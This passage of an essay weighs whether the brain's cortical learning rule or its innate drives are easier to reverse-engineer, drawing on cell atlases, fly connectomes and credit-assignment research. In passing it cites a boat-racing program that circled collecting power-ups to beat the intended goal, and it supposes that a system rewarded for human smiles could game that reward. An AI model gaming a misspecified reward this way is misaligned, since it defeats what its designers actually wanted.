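### Breathing, posture and hormones

Much of what the hypothalamus and brainstem do involves neither reward nor aversion, so it isn't a drive. They control breathing, posture, eye movements and hormone release. The circuit that coordinates swallowing has to be intricate even though it doesn't make an animal want anything.

Chen and Macosko conflate these functions. They use swallowing to show why the steering subsystem needs so many specialised circuits, then describe the same subsystem as the animal's reward function. The complexity of swallowing is a good reason to expect many cell types in the brainstem, but not a reason to think the reward function is complex.

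The atlases don't show how many of these types take part in drives. For the argument to work, drives must involve more cell types than the learning subsystem has, so at least 31 percent of the 3,875 types in the steering regions must serve them. If only a tenth do, drives involve about 390 types, a third of the number in the learning regions. Step 6 could then be true of the steering subsystem as a whole even if the drives were fairly simple.

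It would be hard to say whether some circuits belong to a drive. Breathing continues rhythmically during sleep, but a shortage of air also produces an urge that overrides almost everything else. Hunger can make food attractive, and it can also change hormone levels and body temperature. Whether those changes count as part of the drive depends on the definition of a drive.

Byrnes would probably draw the boundary more widely, because he thinks reflexes can train the learning subsystem even if they carry no reward. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone explains that Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, each trained by its own signal from the steering subsystem. One predicts roughly how rewarding a thought is, and others predict events such as goosebumps, crying or running away. If all these signals count, more of the steering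 subsystem's diversity is relevant to what an animal learns. But the claim is then about teaching signals in general, most of which are not drives.

### Ancestry and reused genes

Some cell types may differ because of how they developed rather than what they do now. Neurons from different parts of the embryo can keep different patterns of gene expression even when they end up with similar functions, so an atlas may count them as several types when their function would justify only one.

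In the fruit fly *Drosophila*, cell type and ancestry are closely connected. The fly's central brain grows from about 100 pairs of stem cells, according to *A high-resolution atlas of the brain predicts lineage and birth order*. Each stem cell has its own combination of active transcription factors, which acts as a "genetic address". Its descendants include pairs of sister cells that develop differently because a signalling system called Notch is on in one and off in the other.

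Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Conservation and divergence of related neuronal lineages in the Drosophila central brain*, mapped the neurons of 18 lineages, each descended from one stem cell. A neuron's lineage and whether its Notch signalling was on or off determined the main route of its fibres, and its time of birth affected the finer branches at the ends. Related lineages produced similar neurons. A lineage could also produce the same shape of neuron more than once, with other shapes in between.

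Ancestry in the fly helps determine the wiring, but it also means that many cell types can come from few instructions. For example, 100 lineages with two Notch settings and 20 birth times would give 4,000 combinations from only 122 labels. If the rules for birth time are partly the same in every lineage, as the shared patterns suggest, adding a type may require very little new information.

Cells also reuse genes. *Single nuclei RNA-sequencing of adult brain neurons derived from type 2 neuroblasts* (2025) reports 161 clusters of neurons from one class of fly stem cell, each with a different combination of active transcription factors. Nobody has yet established whether each combination specifies a type. In mammals, Chen and Macosko report that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have the receptor for GLP-1, a hormone that some weight-loss drugs imitate. The genome needs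 only one gene for this receptor, plus instructions for where to use it.

Work on the fly in 2026 suggests how extensively cell types might share genetic instructions. The University of Michigan's *How new discoveries about ‘ground plans’ for neurons could simplify brain, behavior research* describes about 8,000 kinds of fly neuron as variations on about 200 ground plans. One set of genes coordinates the formation of a plan, and another produces small differences in shape and connections among the neurons that share it.

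A full table for 8,000 types would take 8 megabytes. A table for 200 ground plans takes 5 kilobytes. Recording which plan each of the 8,000 types follows would add 8 kilobytes. Describing how each type departs from its plan would add another 100 kilobytes, if 100 bits per type were enough. The total is about 113 kilobytes, roughly a seventieth of the full table. The 100 bits are a guess, but the example shows that the number of types could greatly overstate the amount of inherited detail.

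Mammals have related genes, many of them important in nervous system development. Josephine Clowney, a biologist at Michigan, says we can't yet test whether the same rules apply to mammalian brains. But one result from the mouse fits the idea that they do. The many cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ from one another in relatively few genes, as we would expect if they were variations on a smaller number of plans.

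### A thousand lines and a large share

Patel's picture of about a thousand one-line reward functions seems to conflict with step 6, because drives that short probably wouldn't take up much of the brain's genetic specification.

Byrnes's explanation of laughter shows how a drive can be simple to state but need several circuits. In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone describes it as a rule in the hypothalamus that makes an animal laugh when it detects signs of mild danger, such as tickling, but has no other reason to think it is in serious danger. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in tickled rats. The rule could be written in one line of code, but it needs one circuit to detect the tickling, another to assess the danger, and a third to produce the laugh. A programmer can call existing functions for these jobs, but the genome has to specify the circuits that perform them.

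Patel pointed out to Marblestone that the innate responses to spiders and to loved ones both have to connect to the same innate visual system, which sounded complicated to him. Marblestone saw this as all the more reason for much of the genome to go into wiring the steering subsystem. But sharing a visual system also makes each drive simpler to specify, because every drive can use it once it exists. The shared parts might take up most of the specification, with each new drive adding little.

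If each of the thousand lines needs four cell types of its own, there are 4,000 types, about as many as the atlases list in the steering regions. If each type has 50 partners, at 13 bits per partner, their connections would take 325 kilobytes. This is 0.4 percent of the constrained DNA, so the drives would fit easily into a small genome. But it is 65 times the size of the table for 200 cortical types, so the drives could account for most of the wiring that the genome specifies in the brain. Patel's picture and step 6 can both be true because one is about the size of the drives relative to the whole genome and the other is about their size relative to the cortex.

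The example shows only that the two claims are compatible. Chen and Macosko argue that animals do need a long list of innate drives. They contrast animals with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level from a reward of plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. An animal can't learn this way because it can't try again after it dies, so it needs earlier warnings such as pain, nausea and bitter tastes. This is a good argument for more than one drive, but it doesn't show whether an animal needs twenty or two thousand.

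Nobody has measured how much of the genome specifies each subsystem. Marblestone had no number to give Patel, but he pointed out that much of the genome is needed just to make a working cell, which is why biologists can learn about human cells from yeast. He suggested counting the genes that distinguish the steering subsystem's cell types and direct their wiring, then comparing the space they take up in the genome with the space taken up by genes that distinguish the visual cortex from the auditory cortex.

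That comparison would be biased towards his conclusion. It would count everything that makes steering cell types different from one another, but for the cortex it would count only the differences between two areas and leave out the instructions for building a cortex. A fairer comparison would set all the DNA that only one subsystem needs, including regulatory DNA, against all the DNA that only the other needs. Much of the relevant DNA probably serves both.

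### Stimulating the cells behind a drive

The evidence linking particular cells to particular drives is better than the evidence for the total count of cell types. In rodents, researchers can make one group of neurons sensitive to light and then activate it through an optical fibre. If an animal that has had plenty of water immediately starts to drink, activity in those neurons is enough to cause drinking. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* cites experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells produced thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea and something like the experience of social isolation.

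These experiments don't show that the neurons contain the whole drive, because a small group of neurons could set off a process that depends on many other cells. Researchers also have to silence the neurons in a thirsty animal to find out whether ordinary thirst depends on them. Drinking alone isn't evidence of reward, because a circuit could produce the movements directly. A better test is whether the animal will work to turn off the stimulation, which would suggest that the stimulation is unpleasant.

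The evidence for air hunger is weaker for another reason. The study that Chen and Macosko cite concerns sensory neurons of the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the lungs and other organs to the brainstem. These neurons have their cell bodies outside the brain. Activating them imitates a signal from the lungs, which shows that the brain responds to that signal but doesn't identify the cells that make breathlessness unpleasant.

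Several types of cell often contribute to one drive. The study cited for thirst found that one population of neurons drives it and another suppresses it. For hunger, The Transmitter's *Neural circuits* page describes a newly discovered type of neuron that responds to the hormone leptin and quickly reduces appetite, which complicates the older idea that two opposing groups of neurons control hunger and fullness. Loneliness involves at least two brain regions. Chen and Macosko cite work on dopamine neurons in the brainstem, and Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and increases social contact when mice are reunited.

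A brain could therefore have thousands of cell types but only a few dozen drives, each with separate cells for detecting a need, suppressing other behaviour and stopping once the need is met. Such a system would still be complex, but because of how each drive works rather than how many there are. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found hypothalamic neurons through which a drive and social contact jointly control mating, so some of the cells may determine when an animal acts on a drive rather than create the drive.

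Human patients, unlike mice, can report what they feel. Chen and Macosko mention cases in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame, extreme generosity or déjà vu. Such reports are striking evidence that these regions can influence complex emotions. But an electrode activates many kinds of cell near its tip, as well as fibres passing through from elsewhere, so we can learn little about cell types from these cases. Déjà vu involves a sense of memory and is not a drive, which suggests that the stimulation also affected the learning subsystem.

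Mapping the connections would help separate the cells that generate a reward from those that only trigger it. According to IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, scientists have no wiring diagram of any mammal's reward circuits.

### The fruit fly as a test

The fruit fly does have a complete wiring diagram, so researchers can test step 4 without the mouse atlases. The FlyWire project traced the neurons in an adult female's brain from electron microscope images. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) sorted the brain's 139,255 neurons into 8,453 types. They used shape and connections rather than RNA, so their types reflect wiring more directly than those in the mouse atlases.

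They also compared this brain with the hemibrain, a partial map of another fly. They proposed that neurons form a type if each is more similar to cells in the other brain than to any other cell in its own. Nearly every hemibrain neuron had a counterpart of similar shape in FlyWire, and most types were highly consistent between the two flies. However, they could not reliably find about a third of the types that earlier researchers had proposed for the hemibrain. Evidently, some fine distinctions that look convincing in one brain can't be reproduced in another, which is a reason to be cautious about the finest mouse types too.

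The fly's wiring would fit into its genome less easily than the worm's but more easily than the human's. FlyWire contains about 15.1 million connections between pairs of neurons. At 18 bits to name each target, a list of them would take 272 million bits, even without connection strengths. The fly's genome has roughly 140 million base pairs and can hold about 280 million bits, so the list would fill almost all of it. A yes-or-no table of connections between the 8,453 cell types would still fill about a quarter. The fly must therefore rely on shorter rules, which may include the ground plans.

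For step 4, the most useful comparison is between the lateral horn and the mushroom body, two regions of the fly brain that receive the same signals. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2020) explains that about 150 projection neurons on each side of the brain carry information about smells to both regions. The lateral horn supports innate responses to smells. The mushroom body is a learning centre, and Chen and Macosko count it as the fly's learning subsystem. If innate wiring needs more labels than learning does, the two regions should differ despite their shared inputs.

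Many cell types do mean complex innate drives. *Drosophila olfaction*, a 2022 review, reports that connections from the projection neurons to the lateral horn follow much the same pattern in every fly. Each mushroom body has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, small neurons that fall into a handful of types. Cells of the same type are nearly identical and receive partly random combinations of inputs. The fly brain as a whole averages about 16 neurons per type. At that rate, the 4,000 Kenyon cells on both sides would make up about 240 types instead of a handful.

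*Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* (2025) describes how smells acquire meaning when the connections between Kenyon cells and output neurons change. About twenty kinds of dopamine neuron provide the teaching signals. So the fly also has many similar cells that learn and a more varied set that guides their learning.

The mushroom body seems to tolerate changes in its size and inputs, as we would expect of a design that evolution enlarges by adding copies. Schlegel and colleagues found signs that it adjusts the total excitation it receives while keeping the ratio of excitation to inhibition constant. A circuit that balances itself this way does not need new instructions for each added cell.

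### How random the mushroom body is

A Kenyon cell has an average of 5.6 claw-shaped endings that receive signals from projection neurons, and it fires only if several of these endings are active together. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (2020) compares them to the synapses on the granule cells of the cerebellum, which Byrnes uses as his example of random mixing. With 54 channels for smell, there are nearly 26 million ways to choose six different ones. Two thousand cells can sample only a tiny fraction of these combinations, so random choice is a simple way to get a wide variety.

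Early studies found no pattern in which inputs each Kenyon cell receives, but later ones did. Projection neurons that carry signals about food smells converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict. Visual, temperature and humidity signals go to particular types of Kenyon cell.

*Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2024) reports a sensitive test of whether Kenyon cells receive random inputs. The researchers measured how strongly certain combinations of inputs recurred across the cells, then shuffled the connections and measured again. For one type of Kenyon cell that receives visual signals, shuffling made no difference, so its inputs looked random. For cells that receive smell signals, the real wiring had slightly more structure than the shuffled wiring. Using the same method, the researchers found much clearer structure one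 stage earlier, where smell receptors connect to projection neurons.

The fly's genome could easily store a list of these choices. Two thousand cells with 5.6 inputs each, at six bits per input, would take about 8 kilobytes. But each Kenyon cell would need a label matching it to its entry in the list, and nearly identical cells have no such labels. In this case, the shortage of labels explains the random wiring better than genome size does. This case also supports step 4, because specifying the wiring innately would require many more cell types.

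Because the mushroom body's wiring is random, a smell activates different Kenyon cells in different flies. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, found that the output neurons still respond similarly across flies, even without learning. This is possible because each output neuron adds up signals from many Kenyon cells. Suppose a smell has a 10 percent chance of activating each of 1,000 Kenyon cells. Different cells will be active in each fly, but the total will usually be between 80 and 120.

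A total that is similar in every fly could support a crude innate preference before any learning, which would be another exception to Byrnes's argument from random wiring. But it may not, because consistent responses can still be useless to the animal.

The central complex, which combines sensory signals to guide movement, makes it hard to explain the fly's cell types mainly by its drives. Many of the 161 clusters from the one class of stem cell belong there. Marblestone told Patel that a fly has innate circuits that use vision to work out which way it is facing and how its flight relates to the wind, and that he would assign their mammalian equivalents to the steering subsystem. These circuits fit step 4, since they are innate and involve many kinds of neuron. But a sense of direction is not a drive, because it helps a hungry fly reach food without making the food attractive. Researchers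 would have to sort the fly's 8,453 types by what they do to find out how much of its diversity belongs to drives, and for most types the wiring diagram is only a starting point for working out their function.

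## Which part is easier to reverse-engineer

Step 7 is the claim that the cortex is easier to reverse-engineer than the innate drives. Even if the earlier steps are all true, so that the cortex runs a compact learning rule and the drives depend on thousands of special circuits, step 7 doesn't follow, because "easier" can mean at least four things. One brain part may be easier than another because its description is shorter, because that description takes less work to find, because an incomplete description is more useful, or because a rougher copy of the part would still work.

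### Four meanings of "easier"

A short description can be very hard to find. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Babylonian astronomers were recording the movements of the planets more than 2,000 years before Newton published the law in 1687. Better records helped, but hiring more astronomers would not have let anyone plan when the discovery would happen.

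A long description can be easier to find if people can compile it item by item. Between 1990 and 2003, the Human Genome Project read most of the 3.1 billion base pairs of human DNA. The work needed new instruments, but reading each additional base didn't require a new theory. Marblestone told Patel that the project cost about $3 billion, or roughly a dollar per base pair, and that the price then fell about a million-fold in ten years as companies learned to read huge numbers of fragments in parallel.

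An unfinished list is also useful. A biologist studying one gene could use its sequence while most of the genome was still unread. You can't predict anything with half of Newton's equation, although people can have a good approximation before they have the law, as they did with Kepler's rules for planetary orbits.

The ease of reverse-engineering also depends on how precise the copy must be. A copy of the cortex may not need to be exact, because a network with slightly wrong settings can often still learn its task. Learning does not correct a wrong reward, however. Chen and Macosko mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It drove in circles collecting power-ups because this earned a higher score than winning the race. A better learner would have exploited the faulty reward more efficiently.

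Genome arithmetic and cell atlases are evidence only about the length of the description. Whether the cortex is easier to reverse-engineer in the other three ways depends on how research on each part is going and on what the copy is for.

### The case for the cortex

A single discovery about the cortex could explain a great deal of tissue, since the learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. How much it would explain depends on how uniform the cortex is. The argument about the cortex in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* doesn't depend on uniformity, though Byrnes thinks uniformity would greatly limit how hard the problem could be.

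His main argument is that researchers have to recover only the learning algorithm, not everything it has learned. His example is OpenAI Microscope, a collection of pictures showing what individual neurons in trained image networks respond to. The pictures are bewilderingly complex, but that complexity came from a fairly simple procedure for adjusting weights, not from an engineer's design.

Researchers can't take the same shortcut with innate drives and have to study the drives themselves. Biologists understand natural selection, the general procedure that produced the drives, but nobody can rerun several hundred million years of it.

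Byrnes thinks engineers could "crib the answers" about architecture and hyperparameters from published neuroscience instead of inventing them. They could also leave some parts out. For example, he considers the cerebellum optional for a machine with general intelligence, because people can live independently and hold a job without one.

This works only where the literature has the answers. The map of 180 cortical areas that Byrnes cites shows the boundaries between areas. It doesn't show how quickly each area learns or which errors it learns to reduce, and an engineer would need to know both.

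Engineers can also replace biological methods with their own. Marblestone told Patel that the cortex might use a poor version of backpropagation that works through only a few layers. If so, an engineer could use the standard version instead. But the engineer would need to know what the network is learning to predict, and Marblestone says nobody knows that for the cortex.

Ideas from AI have already helped to explain one part of the brain's learning system. Temporal difference learning, a method that the computer scientist Richard Sutton helped to develop, calculates how much better or worse things have turned out than the learner expected:

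δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived, *V*(*s*) is the future reward the learner expected in its previous situation, and *V*(*s*′) is what it expects now. The number γ, usually a little below 1, reduces the value of later rewards. If a rat expects three drops of juice, gets five and expects no more, δ is 5 + 0 − 3 = 2. If it gets only the three drops it expected, δ is zero. The activity of many dopamine neurons resembles δ. This resemblance makes it reasonable to look for other compact rules in the brain, but δ describes a signal that reaches the striatum and other regions, not how the cortex changes its own connections.

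Byrnes says he doesn't know whether researchers will understand the cortex, striatum and cerebellum well enough in another 20 years to build the learning part of a general intelligence. He sees no good reason to rule out 5 years, and says it might take 100. He is arguing against the confident claim that the brain is so complicated that the job must take centuries. His wide range is a fair reply to that claim, but it doesn't support step 7, which requires the cortex to be easier to reverse-engineer than something else.

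### How the cortex might assign credit

The greatest obstacle is credit assignment, or knowing which connections to change. Francis Crick explained in 1989 why backpropagation does not fit what is known about the cortex. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, traces the problem to him and concludes that no alternative yet matches backpropagation's combination of generality, scalability and suitability for existing hardware.

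Backpropagation needs more than a return route for errors. According to the review, it also makes three demands on timing and memory:

- The backward calculation can't begin until the forward one has finished.
- The network has to store its activity in the meantime.
- To learn from a sequence, such as a sentence, the network has to keep a record of each moment and work back through it.

A computer can pause between the forward and backward calculations. An animal crossing a road has to keep seeing and moving while it learns.

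Neuroscientists do know a lot about how single synapses change. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* summarises the history. Donald Hebb proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. Experiments on slices of hippocampus, and later on pairs of neurons, confirmed a version of this. Varying the exact timing of the two cells' pulses became the standard way to study it. Later work pointed to calcium as the more direct cause. A moderate, prolonged flow of calcium into the dendrite weakens a synapse, and a large burst strengthens it. The effect also depends on the synapse's position on the dendrite.

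These findings don't explain how millions of synapses change in a coordinated way that improves behaviour. Researchers have proposed several kinds of explanation, some of which overlap.

| Family | What guides the change at a synapse | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast reward | A signal such as dopamine reaches many neurons, and recently active synapses change | Every neuron gets much the same signal, so learning is slow in a large network |
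| Target propagation | Later layers send back the activity they want from earlier ones | The network needs a reliable way to translate targets backwards |
| Equilibrium propagation | The network settles into a stable state, then settles again with its output nudged towards the right answer, and the synapse compares the two | The network has to settle twice and keep the two states apart |
| Predictive coding | Each layer tries to predict another layer's activity, and synapses change to reduce the mismatch | Some cells or parts of cells have to represent the mismatch |
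| Dendritic errors | A neuron compares signals in its dendrites with other signals it receives or with its own output | The feedback has to suit each individual neuron |

*Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, a modelling paper, gives a simple example of learning inside one neuron. The main part of the neuron responds to something important, such as food. Its dendrites receive other signals, such as the sound of a bell, and learn to predict how strongly the neuron will fire. The rule for each synapse on the dendrites is

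ΔW = η(S) × [f(V_soma) − f(p′V_dendrite)] × P.

The term in square brackets is the neuron's actual firing rate minus the rate its dendrites predict. *P* is the recent effect of the incoming signal at that synapse, and η is the speed of learning, which depends on surprise. The constant *p*′ accounts for the weakening of electrical signals between the dendrites and the cell body. If the neuron fires 20 times a second and its dendrites predict 12, the difference is 8, and recently active synapses get stronger. If the prediction is right, the synapses don't change. Experiments have supported a rule of this kind.

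All the information this rule uses is available inside the neuron, so the rule is plausible for living tissue. But it only teaches the neuron to anticipate a signal it already receives. In a network with many layers, something still has to deliver the right teaching signal to neurons far from the final action.

Pyramidal neurons may be well suited to this. Their dendrites near the cell body mostly receive signals from the senses and earlier areas, while those at the far end of a long branch receive feedback from later areas. The review *Local processors* explains how a mismatch between these two inputs could serve as an error signal. The 2025 model in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* combines this idea with target propagation. Each model neuron computes its error as the excitation from higher layers minus the inhibition from neighbouring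 cells, and the network can pass this information through several layers.

The preprint *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) proposes that feedback along particular pathways controls short bursts of pulses, and that these bursts determine how synapses change. Simulated networks with this mechanism learned to recognise images and to earn rewards. In this theory, several types of inhibitory neuron also help control the teaching signals.

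### Recent tests in animals

Simulations can show that a mechanism could work, but not that the cortex uses it. An experiment on mice tested whether individual neurons receive their own teaching signals, one of the main differences between the families. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described the study, led by Mark Harnett and Valerio Francioni, in March 2026.

In ordinary learning, nobody knows whether a particular neuron should become more or less active, so nobody can tell whether a signal is pushing it the right way. The team got around this by making the rule itself:

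1. They chose eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex and linked their activity to a visual display that the mouse could see.
2. Some of the neurons had to become more active, and the others less active, for the mouse to receive a sugary reward.
3. Over about a week, the mice learned to produce the right pattern.
4. Meanwhile, the team used a microscope to record activity in the neurons' dendrites and cell bodies separately.

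The two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites. When the researchers interfered with these signals, the mice failed to learn. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence that the cortex uses teaching signals specific to individual neurons.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the cortex learns *only* from a broadcast reward, because a broadcast would not push the two groups in opposite directions. It doesn't show which theory is correct, since several of the other families also predict signals that differ between neurons. The task was also unusually direct, because the chosen neurons controlled the display themselves, whereas a neuron in the visual cortex normally affects behaviour through many later stages. The experiment doesn't show how the brain works out the right signal for a neuron that far from the result.

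Other experiments suggest that researchers will have to look inside neurons as well as between them. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* (Sehgal, Almeida Filho and colleagues, 2025) connects changes in particular parts of dendrites with the linking of memories that form close together in time. *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (UT Southwestern, 2026) reports that dendrites in the hippocampus seem to process information independently of the cell body. The underlying principle could still be simple, but a model that treats each neuron as a single unit may leave out part of the learning rule.

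Neuroscientists still don't agree on how the cortex assigns credit. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired AI, treats feedback combined with signals such as dopamine as one possibility and says that the brain's mechanisms remain to be established. Marblestone also told Patel about a more basic objection, that AI's vocabulary may be the wrong one for the brain and neuroscientists should develop new concepts from the brain itself. He would fund both the work that borrows from AI and the work that develops new concepts. He guesses that AI's vocabulary will more or less work, but if it doesn't, researchers may be comparing the wrong candidates.

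### Switching hunger on and off

Drives are easier to study in practice because an experimenter can often find the cells behind one drive without a theory of the whole brain. Hunger is the best-known example. AgRP neurons, named after a signalling molecule they make, form a small group near the bottom of the hypothalamus. In 2011, Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson activated these cells with light, and well-fed mice began to eat within minutes, without training.

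The cells are also necessary for normal feeding in adults. In 2005, Serge Luquet and colleagues in Richard Palmiter's laboratory killed them in adult mice, which then stopped eating. From the two experiments, an engineer could draw the simple lesson that when energy runs low, these neurons become active and the animal looks for food.

Further experiments have made the role of AgRP neurons harder to explain. When Luquet's team killed these cells in newborn mice, the animals grew up eating almost normally, so another circuit must be able to take over if the loss happens early enough, though researchers have not fully explained how. In 2015, recordings from Zachary Knight's laboratory showed that the neurons become much less active within seconds of a hungry mouse detecting food, before it takes a bite, even though the mouse goes on to eat a full meal.

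It is also unclear how these neurons motivate the animal. Sternson's laboratory found that mice learn to avoid places and flavours they associate with AgRP activity, which suggests that hunger is unpleasant and food brings relief. Knight's laboratory then found that stimulating the cells before food was available made mice eat later, after the stimulation had stopped, which fits better with a lasting increase in the attraction of food. Both explanations could be true. Someone copying the drive would need to know whether to penalise hunger, reward eating, or do both, because a learning system might respond differently to each.

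So researchers can control hunger in a mouse but cannot yet write down the complete function that its brain computes. The discovery of the leptin-responsive neurons shows that they had not identified all the neurons involved in even one of the most thoroughly studied drives. Partial knowledge is still useful, because a drug developer can act on one receptor without understanding the whole circuit, and a modeller can build a rough version of hunger and improve it later.

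### Thousands of rare types

Most cell types in the steering subsystem have been studied far less than AgRP neurons. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* explains why their rarity makes them hard to study. If a type has only a few thousand cells, a 30 percent loss may be only several hundred cells. Conventional counting methods can't distinguish that loss from ordinary differences between individuals.

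The best-known cases of cell loss in these regions involve neurons visible to the naked eye. The dopamine neurons that die in Parkinson's disease contain a dark pigment, and so do the neurons of the locus coeruleus, a brainstem region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Chen and Macosko suspect that these losses are well known partly because the neurons are easy to see. Other types may be just as vulnerable, but nobody could count them.

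Researchers would therefore need to characterise thousands of cell types exhaustively, since they can't rely on shared circuit principles. This would certainly take more separate experiments than studying the cortex, but teams could divide the work. If each of the 3,875 mouse cell types in regions that mostly belong to the steering subsystem took one laboratory five years, a thousand laboratories could finish in just under 20 years. We can't estimate the time needed to find the cortex's learning rule this way, because twice as many laboratories might find it sooner or might all follow the same mistaken idea.

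A list of cell types would leave out how the drives interact. A thirsty animal that smells a predator has to prioritize one need over another, and Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as both an inventory of drives and an arbiter between them. The 3,875 types form about 7.5 million possible pairs, far too many to test one at a time. Most pairs probably have no important direct interaction, but researchers need a way to find those that do.

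The work could also take less time than the number of neuron types suggests. If mammalian neurons are variations on a smaller number of plans, as fly neurons seem to be, understanding one type would help explain related types. Chen and Macosko's contrast between principles and lists may therefore be too sharp, since there may be shared principles below the cortex that nobody has found yet.

### What the copy is for

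The size of either task depends on what the copy has to do. Byrnes separates the drives that a capable system would need from the rest of the human set. His list of necessary ones is short and tentative:

- a drive for curiosity
- perhaps a drive to pay attention to certain things, such as people, language and technology
- perhaps some signals that help to set up the architecture of the learning subsystem

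He thinks curiosity matters most at the start. An experienced system designing a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that information helps. A new system has not learned this yet, so it needs an innate reason to explore. Curiosity alone might send it in a useless direction, such as finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. An innate interest in people and language would prevent that, and existing software can detect human speech well enough to provide a signal for that interest.

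Byrnes considers this minimal set much easier to build than a copy of everything in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A competent researcher might get it right after a couple of tries, or it might be very hard. He gives a range of 5 to 100 years for the learning subsystem, so this comparison reverses step 7. If the goal is a capable machine, the drives may be the easier part, because engineers can ignore most of them. He expects a couple more years for the remaining engineering, such as making the code fast and training the system. Overall, he guesses 5 to 25 years for superintelligence based on brain-like algorithms, but adds that it could be less or more.

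This comparison depends partly on where one draws the boundary between the cortex and the innate drives. A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from the cortex's organisation, for instance from a general tendency to reduce prediction errors. Byrnes replied that learning from prediction errors differs from *wanting* to reduce them, which requires a circuit that connects cortical activity with reward. He would usually assign that circuit to the brainstem or hypothalamus, though he conceded that this is somewhat arbitrary. If curiosity belonged to the cortex, the minimal set of separate drives would be smaller still.

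Byrnes's evidence that social drives are unnecessary for intelligence comes from human variation. Some people with psychopathic traits understand the world well and make elaborate plans, despite having very different social feelings from most people. Autistic people and people with schizophrenia also have general intelligence, with a range of social motives. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't need one particular balance of social drives, but weaker evidence that it could develop with none, because all these people have some interest in others and grew up in human societies. Byrnes partly allows for this by including attention to people and language in his minimal set.

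The comparison changes if the goal is a machine with human social motives. Byrnes wants to understand these motives because he thinks social instincts underlie the desire to act ethically. A rough imitation might not be enough. A system rewarded whenever people smiled could learn to make them smile in ways nobody wanted, just as the boat-racing program scored points without racing. An engineer would need to know what the human circuits detect, how they combine it with other signals, and when they stop responding.

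Work on mice shows how specific those details can be. In 2025, Catherine Dulac's laboratory reported that some neurons in the hypothalamus are active while a mouse is alone and others when it rejoins its companions. Touch was important. Mice that could see, hear and smell their companions through a divider, but not touch them, still sought extra contact when the divider was removed. A designer who assumed that seeing and hearing others was enough would have built a different drive. Researchers do not yet know how the circuit keeps track of how much company an animal has had, or whether people use matching cells in the same way. A person can feel less lonely after a telephone call, so the human drive must also respond to learned signals that don't involve touch.

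Other goals require different knowledge. A doctor treating obesity needs a few facts about appetite circuits but doesn't need a theory of the cortex. A neuroscientist who wants to explain the whole human brain has to work out how neurons actually learn, rather than substitute backpropagation, and also has to explain swallowing and the cerebellum. Both parts are hard for that neuroscientist, and nobody can yet say which will take longer.

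### What a wiring map would change

A connectome is a map of every neuron and connection in a brain. It would greatly help the study of drives by replacing thousands of separate tracing experiments. Researchers could look up the inputs and outputs of a rare cell type instead of spending years finding them. Some mapping methods would also show which molecules are present. Marblestone explained to Patel that electron microscopes show cell membranes in very thin slices but few molecular details. E11 Bio, a research organisation supported by Marblestone's own, uses light microscopes instead. Light does not damage the tissue, so researchers can wash it and label one set of molecules after another, and the resulting map shows each neuron's cell type.

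Mapping a whole brain's connections is still expensive. Marblestone cited a report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that put the cost of the first complete mouse connectome at several billion dollars. E11 Bio and others hope to reduce this to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about 1,000 times as large, so if the cost grew in proportion, $10 million to $30 million per mouse brain would mean $10 billion to $30 billion for a human one. The steering subsystem takes up less than a tenth of the brain's volume, so mapping it alone might cost less than $1 billion to $3 billion.

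Marblestone wants to map a whole mouse brain, a human steering subsystem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He thinks a concentrated effort costing between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars could make real progress. Comparing species is the most useful part of the plan for understanding social drives. If two related animals differ in how sociable they are, differences between their steering circuits would give researchers a short list of places to look. They would still have to stimulate or silence the cells to find out what each circuit does, as work with the fly's complete wiring diagram has already shown.

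A connectome would help less directly with the cortex. Patel objected that researchers can see every weight in a language model and still can't explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone replied that they can describe the model by its architecture, learning rule and training data, and that a connectome would help recover the same kind of description for the brain. Patel pointed out that people know those things about language models because they built them, not because they read them off the weights. He is right that a wiring map doesn't display a learning rule, but Marblestone claims only that the map would provide many constraints that could rule out some candidates. For example, it would show whether feedback reaches the particular dendrites that a theory needs it to reach.

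Work on songbirds illustrates this. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* reconstructs part of the circuit with which a young bird learns to sing, in a region related to the striatum. Each neuron there receives one set of signals that mark a moment in the song and another that reports the small variations the bird is trying out. The timing signals arrive on the spines of a dendrite, and the variation signals arrive on the shaft between them. The researchers built this layout into a detailed simulation:

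1. A timing signal arrives at a spine.
2. About 15 milliseconds later, a variation signal arrives on the nearby shaft and spreads into the spine.
3. The combination lets in a large amount of calcium, which leaves a temporary mark on the synapse.
4. If the song then sounds better than expected, dopamine arrives and strengthens the marked synapses.

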